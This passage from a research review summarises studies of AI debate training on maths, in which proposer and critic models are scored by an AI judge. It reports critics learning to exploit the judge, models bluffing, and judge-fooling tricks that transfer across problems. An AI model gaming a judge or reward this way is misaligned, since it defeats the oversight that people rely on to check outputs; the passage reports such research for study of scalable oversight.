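Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, trained a proposer and a critic on competition maths with a similar method. With a weak judge, the proposer became more accurate than one trained without a critic, though less accurate than one trained on correct answers. But the critic learned to exploit the judge, which increasingly rejected correct solutions. With a stronger judge, the same problem appeared later and was less severe.

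A proposer can still improve with such a judge. Suppose the judge approves 30 percent of right solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones. It rejects most right solutions, but a right solution is still three times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. This may be enough for a developer who wants only the proposer's answers, but not for someone who wants to use the verdicts to label solutions as right or wrong.

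Wells and colleagues blame their result on a critic that gains nothing from agreeing with a correct solution and also speaks last. Kenton and colleagues' main experiment had both features, yet the judge remained reliable. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Wells and colleagues used problems that were too easy for the model and then handicapped it by restricting its reasoning. The length of the critiques may also explain the result. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, probably more than 500 words, and Kenton and colleagues' critics also came to dominate when they had no word limit.

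Wells and colleagues call their results preliminary. The published comparison comes from a single random starting point, and they put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the version without a critic.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic must train alongside the generator. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had models write many answers and kept the ones that did best with the judge, without changing the models. Accuracy rose, and longer debates made the judge harder to exploit. But selecting the best critiques as well as the best solutions had no measurable benefit. In Kenton and colleagues' early tests, by contrast, critics that did not train alongside the generator did not help. Perhaps a fixed critic can handle the best of a limited number of attempts, but not a generator that keeps learning how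 to get past it.

Rewards that follow a theoretical protocol do not guarantee success either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained AI agents to play the prover-estimator game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They reported that incentives still went wrong, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### What an opponent changes and leaves exposed

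In an early test, Kenton and colleagues replaced the critic with a second solution and asked the judge to choose the better one, much as voters do on Arena. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw only one solution, because the judge chose partly on features other than correctness. The benefit of debate seems to come from criticism, which can direct the judge's attention to a mistake, rather than from rivalry alone.

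Criticism makes it riskier for the generator to bluff, but the critic can bluff too. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave the critic the correct verdicts during training. It learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth, so an honest critic may lose even when it has the right answer. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too resistant to changing its verdict.

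Tricks that fool the judge on one problem may also transfer easily to others. Rewards gained from an AI judge carried over to new problems better than rewards gained from correct answers did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge tends to have the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem may need different mathematics. If so, a model could learn tricks on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool and use them on many others.

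All these debate training results come from tasks where researchers could establish the right answer. Kenton and colleagues used maths problems, as did Wells and colleagues, while Arnesen and colleagues used questions about a known text. In maths, a critic can often point to a line that the judge can recalculate. Research plans and policy advice have fewer lines that can be checked this way, and Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones there. Even in maths, they scored only the final answer, so a generator that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning would still count as correct.
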